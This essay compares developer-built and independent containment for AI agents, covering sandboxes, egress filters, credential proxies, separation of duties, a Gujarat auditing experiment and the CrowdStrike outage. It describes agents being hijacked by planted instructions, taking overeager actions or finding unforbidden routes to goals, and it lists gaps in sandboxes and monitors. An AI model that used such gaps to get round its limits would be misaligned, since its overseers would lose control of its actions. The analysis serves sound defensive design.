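# Who should build the containment for AI agents: their developers or independent suppliers

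## What containing an AI agent involves and who can do each part

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. If a user asks about a crashing program, a chatbot gives advice, whereas a coding agent opens the program's files, changes them and runs the result. To do this, the agent needs access to a computer, and often to a network and somebody's passwords. It may misuse that access because it makes a mistake, because a stranger has planted instructions in something it reads, or because it finds a way to reach its goal that nobody thought to forbid.

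Companies therefore use containment, which means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. The agent's developer can build these limits, or an independent supplier can build them as a product that works with any agent. The two can also split the work, often leaving some of it to the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the agent on its own systems. The choice matters because these parties have different things at stake. The developer sells the agent, the supplier sells the limits, and the deployer has files within the agent's reach.

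### A bug fix, from request to pushed change

A programmer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout code. The agent has to read files, run tests, download a package the fix needs, and push the change to the shared copy of the code on GitHub.

The model produces only text, so it can do none of this alone. Software around it, called the harness, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the hosted agent service of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and defines the harness as the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls. The sandbox is the restricted environment in which Claude runs code and edits files. Anthropic's engineers first kept the harness and sandbox in one container, then separated them so that they could replace either without disturbing the other. They did this mostly for reliability,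 but once the harness reaches the sandbox through a narrow interface, a different company can also supply the sandbox.

The lightest way to limit an agent's access to files on the programmer's own laptop is an operating-system sandbox, in which the kernel (the core program that controls files, memory and devices) checks what each command tries to access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on Apple's macOS and bubblewrap, an open-source tool, on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can by default read nearly the whole computer but write only inside the project folder. If the programmer's tax records are outside that folder, the command can't damage them, but it can read them unless someone narrows the rule.

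Tests are programs that start other programs, and the kernel applies the same limits to every program they start. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The harness's permission rules govern the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and connectors to outside services run on the laptop with no sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several heavier options that put the whole agent behind one boundary, including a container and a virtual machine.

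These options differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but normally shares the host computer's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose the host. The gVisor project, which develops open-source isolation software, describes a workload behind kernel-level filters alone as "only one system call away from host compromise". A virtual machine has its own kernel inside a boundary that the hardware enforces, but it needs reserved memory and has to start a second operating system. gVisor's own method falls between the two. It handles the program's system calls in a kernel written from scratch in Go and passes none of them directly to the host kernel. An attacker would have to defeat both gVisor and the host kernel, which share no code.

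A microVM reduces the overhead of a virtual machine. Amazon's Firecracker can start up to 150 microVMs per second on one server, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work*, which is fast enough for a supplier to use a new one for every task. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code also gives each session a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the code, so if our programmer had started the job there, the agent could not have reached the tax records.

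Downloading the package involves egress control, which filters the network connections that leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels: no network; a "Trusted" list of package registries, GitHub and similar sites; a custom list; or everything. Trusted is the default, so the agent can download the package but can't connect to an unknown server. The filter doesn't check what the package contains, and a malicious package's code can do whatever the sandbox permits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore calls for both file limits and network limits. The code could send out any key it can read if there were no network limit, or change the system to gain network access if there were no file limit.

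Pushing the change requires a credential, and the best protection is to keep that credential away from the agent. In a cloud session, the programmer's real GitHub token never enters the virtual machine. The software inside holds a narrower credential. A proxy outside the machine checks that credential and confirms that the push goes to the session's working branch before attaching the real token. A hijacked agent therefore couldn't steal the token, though it could still wreck that branch.

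None of these layers can check whether a bug fix is correct. An agent trying to fix the checkout could make it charge every customer twice and still stay within all its limits. gVisor's *Security Model* acknowledges more generally that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Developers also protect users by working on the model. They train it to resist planted instructions and add classifiers, which are models that review each action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates these measures from containment because they only shape what an agent tends to do, and it reports how often they fail. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive tries. The classifier that can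 replace permission prompts in Claude Code misses roughly 17% of overeager actions. Asking the user to approve each action isn't obviously better, because users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew.

These odds are decent for a single bug fix but poor for an agent that runs thousands of tasks or faces a patient attacker. Withholding a credential doesn't depend on such odds, because the agent lacks it whether it is confused, hijacked or following a careless order from its user. Containment does fail, but the cause is a flaw in the code or a gap in the rules, which someone could in principle have found by checking.

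Only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps private, but outsiders can sell limits on an agent's access to files or connections, because these require no knowledge of the model. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) put three agents from different makers (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent) into separate gVisor sandboxes on one machine. They admit that the setup makes no practical sense. The demonstration shows that quite different agents can work inside one isolation product, though it didn't include any attempt to break out.

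### Mechanism and policy

Even a small sandbox has two parts that different people can own. The mechanism enforces limits, and the policy says what the limits are.

bubblewrap's maintainers are blunt about which part is theirs. They call it a toolkit, "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy", and say that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments that another program passes to it. Whoever writes that other program is responsible for the security model. They apply the rule to actual flaws as well: when an application packaged with Flatpak, a Linux system for distributing software, turned out to be able to send input to the terminal outside its sandbox, they classed the flaw as Flatpak's.

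By the same rule, the sandbox on our programmer's Linux laptop is the work of several parties. The bubblewrap project wrote the mechanism, Anthropic wrote the default policy and the code that applies it, and the programmer may have added a folder to that policy. Calling the sandbox "developer-built" therefore gives Anthropic slightly too much credit. A sound mechanism will also enforce a bad policy. If the shop lets its cloud sessions reach any site on the internet, the virtual machine is as strong as before, but the agent can send the customer list anywhere.

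The builder of the mechanism also decides how much policy anyone else can set. A company can use centrally managed settings to require Claude Code's built-in sandbox for all its programmers. To require a container, it needs separate device-management tools, because Claude Code doesn't enforce one. In the cloud version, administrators can offer a shared environment with a chosen level of network access, but they can't apply a single list of allowed sites to every member's own environments.

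### The reference monitor

A standard for judging such mechanisms has existed since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might write programs to attack it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what an outside authority has allowed. AI agents pose much the same problem, because they are also a source of unvetted programs that run on behalf of a legitimate user.

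Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checkpoint can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some program may skip the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

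Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware check that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory did not qualify as a reference monitor because it was not always invoked. To read or print anything, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the check suspended. The operating system could itself be considered the reference monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. On tampering, Anderson only pointed to the number of test attacks that had already succeeded.

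The same questions apply to an agent's sandbox. Claude Code's local sandbox is not always invoked, since it doesn't cover the built-in file tools and, unless an administrator turns the option off, lets a command run outside the sandbox if the user agrees. By Anderson's reasoning, the harness and the user's approval are then part of the security apparatus, and approval is a weak check when users say yes 93% of the time. The cloud version's list of allowed sites has similar gaps by design, because traffic to GitHub, to Anthropic's own servers and through connectors travels by other channels, each of which needs its own check. On size, Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU, an older and more general program for the same purpose. That is a real gain, but the host kernel underneath also has to be sound, and it is large.

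Anderson also warned that where the manufacturer maintains the operating system, the customer has no way to certify that nobody has left a hidden entrance in it. He wanted the security functions gathered into one or a few modules, written by vetted people under controlled conditions. I don't think this amounts to a case for independent suppliers, because a customer who can't inspect an independent supplier's code is no better off.

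 The size requirement helps the customer more, because a small mechanism is one that somebody other than its builder can realistically check.

### Five jobs and three arrangements

Containing an AI agent involves five jobs: building the containment mechanism, setting its policy, running it, checking it, and paying when it fails. Whether developers should do the work or leave it to others is a separate question for each job. The usual assignments are roughly as follows.

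| Job | Developer-built | Independent layer | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the mechanism | Developer, largely from existing parts | Isolation supplier | Developer builds the harness; supplier or deployer builds the sandbox |
| Setting the policy | Developer writes defaults; deployer may change them | Deployer, starting from the supplier's defaults | Deployer for the sandbox; developer for the harness |
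| Running it | Developer in its cloud; deployer on its own machines | Deployer, or the supplier as a hosted service | Each runs its own part |
| Checking it | Developer, and outsiders as far as they have access | Supplier; deployer and developer can test it too | Each checks its own part; the join has no obvious owner |
| Paying when it fails | Whoever suffers the loss, until a contract or court shifts it | The same | The same |

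People in accounting and security have long asked whether one party can safely hold several of these jobs, and David Clark and David Wilson gave the question a formal model in 1987. The arrangements also overlap in practice. Anthropic has three containment designs of its own for different products, but its documentation also points customers to Docker Sandboxes, a free microVM product from the software company Docker.

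Mixed arrangements are becoming common. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced an agent-building kit that combines a harness designed for OpenAI's models with sandboxed execution. Customers can bring their own sandbox or, AI News reported, choose an outside provider such as Cloudflare, E2B, Modal or Vercel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* reports that the harness is kept separate from the machines that run the model's code, which keeps credentials off those machines.

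Anthropic's *Security model* sets out in unusual detail how responsibilities are divided when a customer of its agent service runs the sandbox. Anthropic is responsible for the integrity of sessions and of the work queue, and for keeping customers separate from one another. The customer is responsible for the sandbox's contents and hardening, the network rules, the storage of keys, and the retention or deletion of logs. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox and could not detect a compromised component inside it. It may notice odd use of a stolen key but can't know that the key was stolen. The customer therefore controls four of the jobs for its part of the system and, unless it hires someone, is also the only party checking its own work. For the comparable option in Claude Code, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* tells customers to plan for engineers to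 maintain it and strongly recommends the hosted version to most enterprises. That advice is probably sound for a small company, though Anthropic sells the hosted version.

### When the developer is also the deployer

A customer who buys an agent can tighten the policy, put a different sandbox around the agent, or buy another one. When a laboratory trains and tests its own agents, or uses them on its own systems, the developer is also the deployer, so there is no separate customer to take these steps.

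Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Containing models in training or testing is also difficult because the laboratory has to set limits before it knows what the model can do, which may be what the test is meant to find out.

Technical needs also differ. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), the security engineer Ashley Kingscote thinks that ready-made products may be enough for coding agents on a laptop but that tests of hacking ability need a whole system of isolation, monitoring and response, which testers should build themselves for maximum control. Kingscote also quotes an OpenAI developer's reply to critics of the company's security. The developer agreed that sandboxing is important, "especially during model training and evaluation", but argued that the task is much harder than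 putting a model in a box. These are practitioners' opinions, and neither practitioner compares failure rates. If they are right, though, the technical case for building in-house is strongest where one company already sets the policy, runs the system and checks it, and where outsiders harmed by the agent, who neither supply nor deploy it, have had no say in any of this.

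## Separation of duties in security and auditing

A laboratory that builds, runs and checks the limits on its own agents is combining jobs that an accountant would give to different people. Under the accounting rule of separation of duties, no one person or body should both carry out a sensitive action and approve or check it. If a single clerk at the online shop could order goods, confirm their arrival and pay the invoice, that clerk could pay a friend for goods that never came. If three clerks split these jobs, the same fraud would require collusion.

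Computer scientists adopted separation of duties in the 1970s and 1980s. Their versions of the rule all require a second party, but are much less clear about whether that party can be a colleague or must work for another company, which is the question that matters for containment.

### Two keys for one lock

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under one of them, separation of privilege, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. The owner can keep the keys apart and make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

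The proxy that keeps the real GitHub token out of a Claude Code cloud session works roughly like a two-key system, since a hijacked agent has only one of the keys. But Anthropic designed both halves, so it protects the programmer from a hijacked agent but not from a mistake Anthropic made in both.

Saltzer and Schroeder list organisations alongside programs and individuals, without preferring any of them. They meant their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review but may turn out to be fine.

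Another of the eight principles, more relevant to who should build containment, is that designers should minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Somebody has to certify shared machinery to every user's satisfaction, which is harder than satisfying one or two. This counts a little against running every agent on a single isolation product, since one flaw would expose everybody. But the proposed remedy was to let dissatisfied users substitute a part of their own, which favours containment that a deployer can replace, whoever built it.

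### Who may certify and who may run

David Clark worked at MIT and David Wilson at the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney. In their 1987 paper they argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas a business cares more about whether its records are right. The paper made an impression. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting that computing societies and US government bodies sponsored that October in response to it. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then the National Bureau of Standards.)

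In the Clark-Wilson model, users never change important data directly. They can only run certified programs, called transformation procedures, and certifying one means establishing that it always takes the data from one valid state to another. A procedure that moves money between two accounts, for instance, must leave the total unchanged. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each with three parts:

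(user, procedure, the data items that the procedure may touch for that user)

Before running anything, the system confirms who the user is and checks that the combination is on the list. Each procedure also records enough detail to reconstruct what happened, in a log that nobody can erase.

Separation of duties applies at two points. Somebody has to certify the list of procedures each user may run, to make sure that no user's procedures add up to a complete fraud. And only a person with authority to certify a procedure may change the list for that procedure, and that person must not be allowed to run it. Someone who could do both could write a procedure that pays their own bank account and then run it. The threat is therefore an insider who misuses legitimate access. Clark and Wilson accepted that the method fails if insiders collude, and suggested choosing people for a task at random, so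 that collusion would be safe only by chance.

At the online shop, the procedures would be the operations that the sandbox allows, such as running the tests, fetching a package from an approved registry or pushing to a working branch, and the policy would be the list of these operations. A security engineer may write and certify the policy, and only that engineer or a colleague with the same authority may change it. The programmers may run the agent under the policy, but the engineer may not run it on the shop's live code. The arrangement fails if the agent can write to the folder that holds the policy. It also fails if programmers can add folders to the policy or approve a command to run outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's local sandbox allows unless an administrator prevents it.

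Barring the engineer from using the agent is a nuisance in a small firm, and practitioners objected early on that the model was too strict. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. They found that its policy was well defined, sensible and included separation of duty, yet failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They were also interested in "dynamic" separation, where what a person may do depends on what they have already done. Two engineers at the shop could then each write and approve policy changes, as long as neither approved their own. Many software teams already review code this way, and it is probably the version that a small deployer could accept.

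A language model does not fit easily into Clark and Wilson's scheme, which requires any procedure that accepts raw input from outside to either turn it into valid data or reject it. An agent reads web pages, bug reports and other people's code, and nobody can certify that a model will handle every such text properly. It makes more sense to treat the model as a gullible user with a short list of permitted procedures. Because models can be fooled, some caution also seems warranted about having one model approve another's actions. Requiring two people is a safeguard because they are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time, but two copies of one model may well be fooled by the same input.

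When the shop buys an agent with a built-in sandbox, the developer made the sandbox but does not run the agent on the shop's code. This satisfies the literal Clark-Wilson rule, which bars the same person from both certifying and executing. The usual worry about developer-built containment is that a company selling an agent has a reason to keep the limits from hindering the agent, and a rule against insider fraud only partly addresses that. The literal rule does apply when a laboratory runs its own agents, because its staff then both certify and execute, but the laboratory could comply by giving those jobs to different employees.

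### Separate teams and separate companies

US federal agencies work from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures whose current edition dates from 2020. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires each organisation to identify and document which duties need separating between individuals, and to set up people's access to match. NIST does not prescribe the list of duties. The control is meant to address abuse of authorised privileges by making it harder for people to act maliciously without colluding. NIST's most concrete example is that the security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. NIST revised parts of the catalogue in August 2025 but left AC-5 unchanged.

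AC-5 divides duties among "different individuals or roles" and does not mention a second company. The shop or an AI laboratory could satisfy it by having one employee manage the sandbox policy and another manage the logs. NIST does warn that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together. That is good advice for agents, because an engineer with no access to the log server may still be able to reach it through an agent that has access.

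NIST addresses the choice between colleagues and outsiders in its controls on who authorises a system to operate. Several officials from the same organisation can decide jointly, which NIST says already increases independence and puts separation of duties into practice. Alternatively, at least one of the officials can come from an external organisation. NIST says this may be necessary when outside bodies have "a vested interest or equities in the outcome", for example because their systems are connected or their information is at stake. On that reasoning, two internal signatures are enough for an agent that only touches the shop's own code, but an agent that can reach the payment company's systems might also need the payment company's signature.

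Two teams in one firm usually report, at some level, to the same executive, who can overrule the team doing the checking when a launch is late. They also share a budget, and both are affected by bad news that lowers the share price. An outside firm has its own management and can refuse to approve the system at the risk of losing one client, whereas an employee who refuses may be risking a career. It may also bring experience from other clients' failures. But it knows the system less well, and giving it the access it needs is itself a risk. If one client provides most of its income, it may also be reluctant to refuse.

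### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Researchers have studied that last problem in a field experiment, though in pollution control rather than computing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. 3ie, which helped fund the study, calls it the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation.

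Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Despite these safeguards, everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

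The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of funds |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
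| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Late in the second year, they also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the re-checks in both groups.

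Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. They reported a suspicious 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the re-checks found only 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution when the plant wasn't choosing and paying it. This suggests that the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, and not simply from better firms signing up.

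Plants also polluted less under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was mostly because their waste water was cleaner; the effect on air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring severe punishment.

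The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with re-checks, and if nobody re-checked, a plant could secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor. Two years is a short time, and the re-checkers might eventually have been corrupted too. The researchers tentatively estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on several strong assumptions.

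In both groups, the auditors were fully separate companies from the plants, but under the old system this separation did very little. An outside firm that tests a developer's sandbox would be in much the same position as those auditors if the developer picks it, pays it and can choose a more lenient one next year.

The comparison isn't exact. Duflo and colleagues note that in markets with few auditors, reputation gives better incentives even when the client does the hiring, though they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also think longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A tester also needs time to learn a sandbox. Re-checking a tester's result would be harder than re-checking a pollution reading. Two competent people with the same instruments should get similar readings from one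 chimney, but when a tester finds no way out of a sandbox, the sandbox may be secure, or the tester may be lenient or not very skilled.

### What auditors may not sell

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, forbids a firm that audits a public company to sell that company certain other services. These include bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing, management functions and legal work. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning slightly more from the company for consulting and other services than for the audit. An auditor that had designed a client's accounting system would be judging its own work, and one with a large consulting contract would have more to lose from giving an unwelcome opinion.

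Congress kept the arrangement in which companies pay for their own audits. It created a body to oversee auditors but, as Duflo and colleagues point out, did not adopt the mandatory auditor rotation that three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but auditors there still filed false reports.

NIST applies similar tests to people who assess computer security. Independent assessors should not assess their own work, act as management or employees of the organisation they are assessing, advocate for it, or create a mutual or conflicting interest with it. These conditions concern what the assessor does and stands to gain, so being a separate company is not enough to meet them.

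### Building is a different job from checking

Of the five jobs in containment, these rules mostly separate checking from the other four. Clark and Wilson also separate setting the policy from running under it. None of the rules requires anyone other than the agent's developer to build the mechanism. In Gujarat, the plants kept control of their own pollution controls, and the worst polluters still cut their pollution once the regulator could expect truthful reports. Honest outside testing might likewise lead a developer to build a better sandbox itself, provided that a bad result has consequences for the developer.

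A supplier that builds the containment can't also check it independently, for the same reason that auditing rules bar an auditor from designing its client's accounting system. A deployer that buys an isolation product because its supplier is independent still needs a third company, or its own staff, to test it.

A good reply to all this is that containment is itself a kind of checking, since a reference monitor checks every access that a program attempts. On this view, the sandbox checks what the agent does, so a developer that makes both is checking its own work.

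The reply has some force, but the Gujarat auditors decided what to write down after each visit, with the next fee in mind, whereas a finished sandbox applies the same rules to every command, whatever its maker would prefer. The maker's interests affect the sandbox earlier, when somebody decides which folders the agent can write to, which sites it can reach and whether the sandbox is on at all, and they can affect it again with every update. This is a better case for letting someone else set the policy, and for testing each new version, than for having another company build the sandbox.

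NIST does offer one argument for using different builders, which concerns shared flaws rather than honesty. For systems that pass information between security domains, such as from a secret network to a public one, its catalogue includes the option of two independent filters for each type of data. It defines independence as different code and different supporting libraries, and gives the example of two image filters that use different vendors' libraries. One flaw is then unlikely to defeat both filters. An outside sandbox around an agent that already has a built-in one could bring the same benefit, but the two sandboxes might share code. Anthropic's sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, so an independent product that also relied on bubblewrap would share any flaw in it. A deployer who wants this protection has to find out what code is in each layer, not just who supplied it.

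Independent suppliers look better on the question of who chooses and pays. A plant in Gujarat had little reason to want an accurate audit, since its pollution mostly harmed other people. A deployer that buys a bad sandbox could lose its own files, so it has a reason to prefer a strict supplier. That reason weakens when the harm falls on outsiders. A deployer might be happy with a cheap product that protects its customer list but lets the agent connect to anyone else's server. Buying that product from an independent supplier wouldn't help the owners of those servers. Something like NIST's joint authorisation would protect them better, because an outside body with a stake in the result has to agree before the system runs.

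## Windows and outside security software

Businesses have long bought protection for Windows from companies other than Microsoft. These products, once called antivirus and now usually endpoint security, watch what programs do on a computer and block the harmful ones. They are the closest precedent for an independent isolation layer, because they run inside a system that another company owns. Since 2006 Microsoft has also sold competing products, and it has argued with the outside suppliers about how deep their access to Windows should go.

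### Why security companies wanted the kernel

Most programs on a Windows computer run in user mode, where they depend on the kernel for nearly everything. A security product that runs there receives only the information the kernel reports to it, and malware with administrator rights may be able to shut it down. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why Falcon, the company's endpoint product, has a driver, which is code that Windows loads into the kernel. The driver can monitor new processes and file changes across the whole system and block malicious ones immediately. It also loads early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

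This partly meets two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, since a driver is hard to avoid and hard to tamper with. It falls well short of the third, that the checkpoint be small enough to verify. A driver isn't isolated from the rest of the kernel, so one error can crash the whole computer, and every product adds code to the kernel. Sophos, a British security company, has described five kernel drivers in its Windows product. Two intercept file and process activity, and two intercept network traffic. Windows requires the fifth before an outside product can register and switch off Microsoft's own security software.

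### The Vista dispute

In 2006 Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, and its rivals objected to two features. One was PatchGuard, which stops other software from altering the kernel. Some security products had been changing the table that the kernel uses to find the code for each system call, so that their own code ran first when a program opened a file. Malware could change the table in the same way.

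The other was Windows Security Center, which warns users whose PC has no working firewall or antivirus software, as Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) explains. Virus Bulletin's *Vista issues worry vendors* (2006) reported that Security Center was the main worry of Symantec, then a leading antivirus company, which was sending people to Europe to lobby the EU. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported that Symantec's competitor McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of shutting security companies out of vital parts of the system. Neither company had filed a formal complaint as of early October, according to the blog post *McAfee, Symantec Think Vista Unfair* (2006).

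Microsoft's Ben Fathi told eWeek that the rivals wanted "a less secure operating system to keep the patients sick" so they could keep selling the medicine. He was at least right that PatchGuard improved security. *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security*, by Symantec's own researcher Conover, found that Vista's kernel protections brought "a dramatic reduction of its overall attack surface", though it also found weaknesses that malware might exploit. PatchGuard also hurt defenders, because products that watched for suspicious behaviour would work less well without their old access to the kernel. The vendors told eWeek that Microsoft's promised alternatives fell short, but Microsoft disputed this.

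The two sides also disagreed about whether the restriction applied equally. Symantec implied that Microsoft's products could get round PatchGuard. Microsoft replied that OneCare, its consumer security service, had no more access to kernel patching than anyone else, eWeek reported. McAfee gave the impression that the restriction applied to every version of Vista. Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* called this dishonest because Microsoft had not restricted the 32-bit version, largely out of consideration for companies like McAfee.

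Microsoft seems to have made a partial concession in mid-October, though it kept PatchGuard. eBrandz's *Microsoft Opening up Vista Kernel to Security Vendors* (2006), a thin source, reported that the company would make key components available to its rivals, apparently under pressure from the EU.

### What Microsoft promised in 2009

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, later investigated whether Microsoft was withholding technical information that other companies' products needed to work with Microsoft's. Microsoft responded with a public undertaking on 16 December 2009. That October, Microsoft had acknowledged that it included one of the clauses because security companies had asked for it.

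That clause, paragraph 42 of Microsoft's undertaking (2009), requires Microsoft to document any Windows programming interface that its own security products use and to let outside security products use it too. Microsoft must do this by the time outsiders receive the first stable test version of the relevant Windows release. If publishing the details would create a security risk, Microsoft may keep them out of its public documentation but must then license the interface to security vendors on fair terms and without royalties.

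The clause required Microsoft to treat rival security products the same as its own. It gave nobody a right to run code in the kernel, and the word "kernel" does not appear in the undertaking. If Microsoft's antivirus had used only user-mode interfaces, Microsoft could have offered its rivals the same ones and closed the kernel to every security product, including its own. The clause did make it hard for Microsoft to remove rivals from the kernel while keeping its own product there. Some people have since blamed the EU for keeping outsiders in the kernel, but that overstates what Microsoft agreed to.

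Enforcement was fairly weak. Microsoft alone made the interoperability promises, whereas the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) settled a separate case about web browsers on the same day with a formal decision. The Commission said it would monitor the promises' effect while its investigation stayed open, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009). Companies that took a licence under the undertaking could go to court or arbitration. Webster's *The EU and Microsoft Settle Browser Issue* (2009) passes on a summary of this remedy as "you can sue them if you can afford to". Microsoft could also end the undertaking on a year's notice, from December 2019 at the earliest.

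### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, which has since acted as an adviser to OpenAI, separates mechanism from policy in Falcon. The mechanism is the sensor, a program on each computer that includes the kernel driver. Every new version goes through Microsoft's certification tests. The policy includes small files that specify which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for. These files are configuration data and don't alter the sensor's code, so CrowdStrike can send them out quickly when attackers change their methods.

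In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months because the tests and the early files all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in that field. The company's checking program passed it because that program was also written to expect 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and because it was running in the kernel, the error crashed Windows.

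About 8.5 million PCs went down in the CrowdStrike outage (Cimpanu, 2026, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*). It took television stations off the air, disrupted airlines and led hospitals to cancel appointments (The Independent, *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*). Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again, within the normal weekly variation.

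Microsoft's certification couldn't catch the fault because it tests each sensor with the pattern files that exist at the time, and the fault appeared only with a later file. CrowdStrike had also released that file without a staged rollout, in which a few machines would have received it first. The company now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when and where they install them. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

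CrowdStrike's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) puts the company's expenses from the incident at about $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million the year after, after insurance. A court dismissed a shareholders' suit in January 2026, and that judgment is final. Delta Air Lines, a customer, sued for gross negligence and computer trespass, among other things. CrowdStrike moved to dismiss the case, but part of it was allowed to proceed, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed the report in March 2026.

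Airline passengers, who had neither supplied nor chosen Falcon, fared worse. According to a CrowdStrike announcement, a court dismissed their suit in June 2025 because a federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. The court held that the law applied even though the defendant was a software company. The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026. Customers can also have trouble with their own insurers. United Airlines' cyber insurer refuses to cover the airline's losses, arguing that others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

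### Out of the kernel, on Microsoft's terms

Two months after the crash, Microsoft met with security companies and began work on the Windows endpoint security platform. Its interfaces let security products watch the system and block activity from user mode. Selected partners got a private preview in 2025, and Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced general availability on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. The first release covers areas such as files, processes and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Microsoft's list does not mention network traffic, which accounts for two of the five drivers Sophos described.

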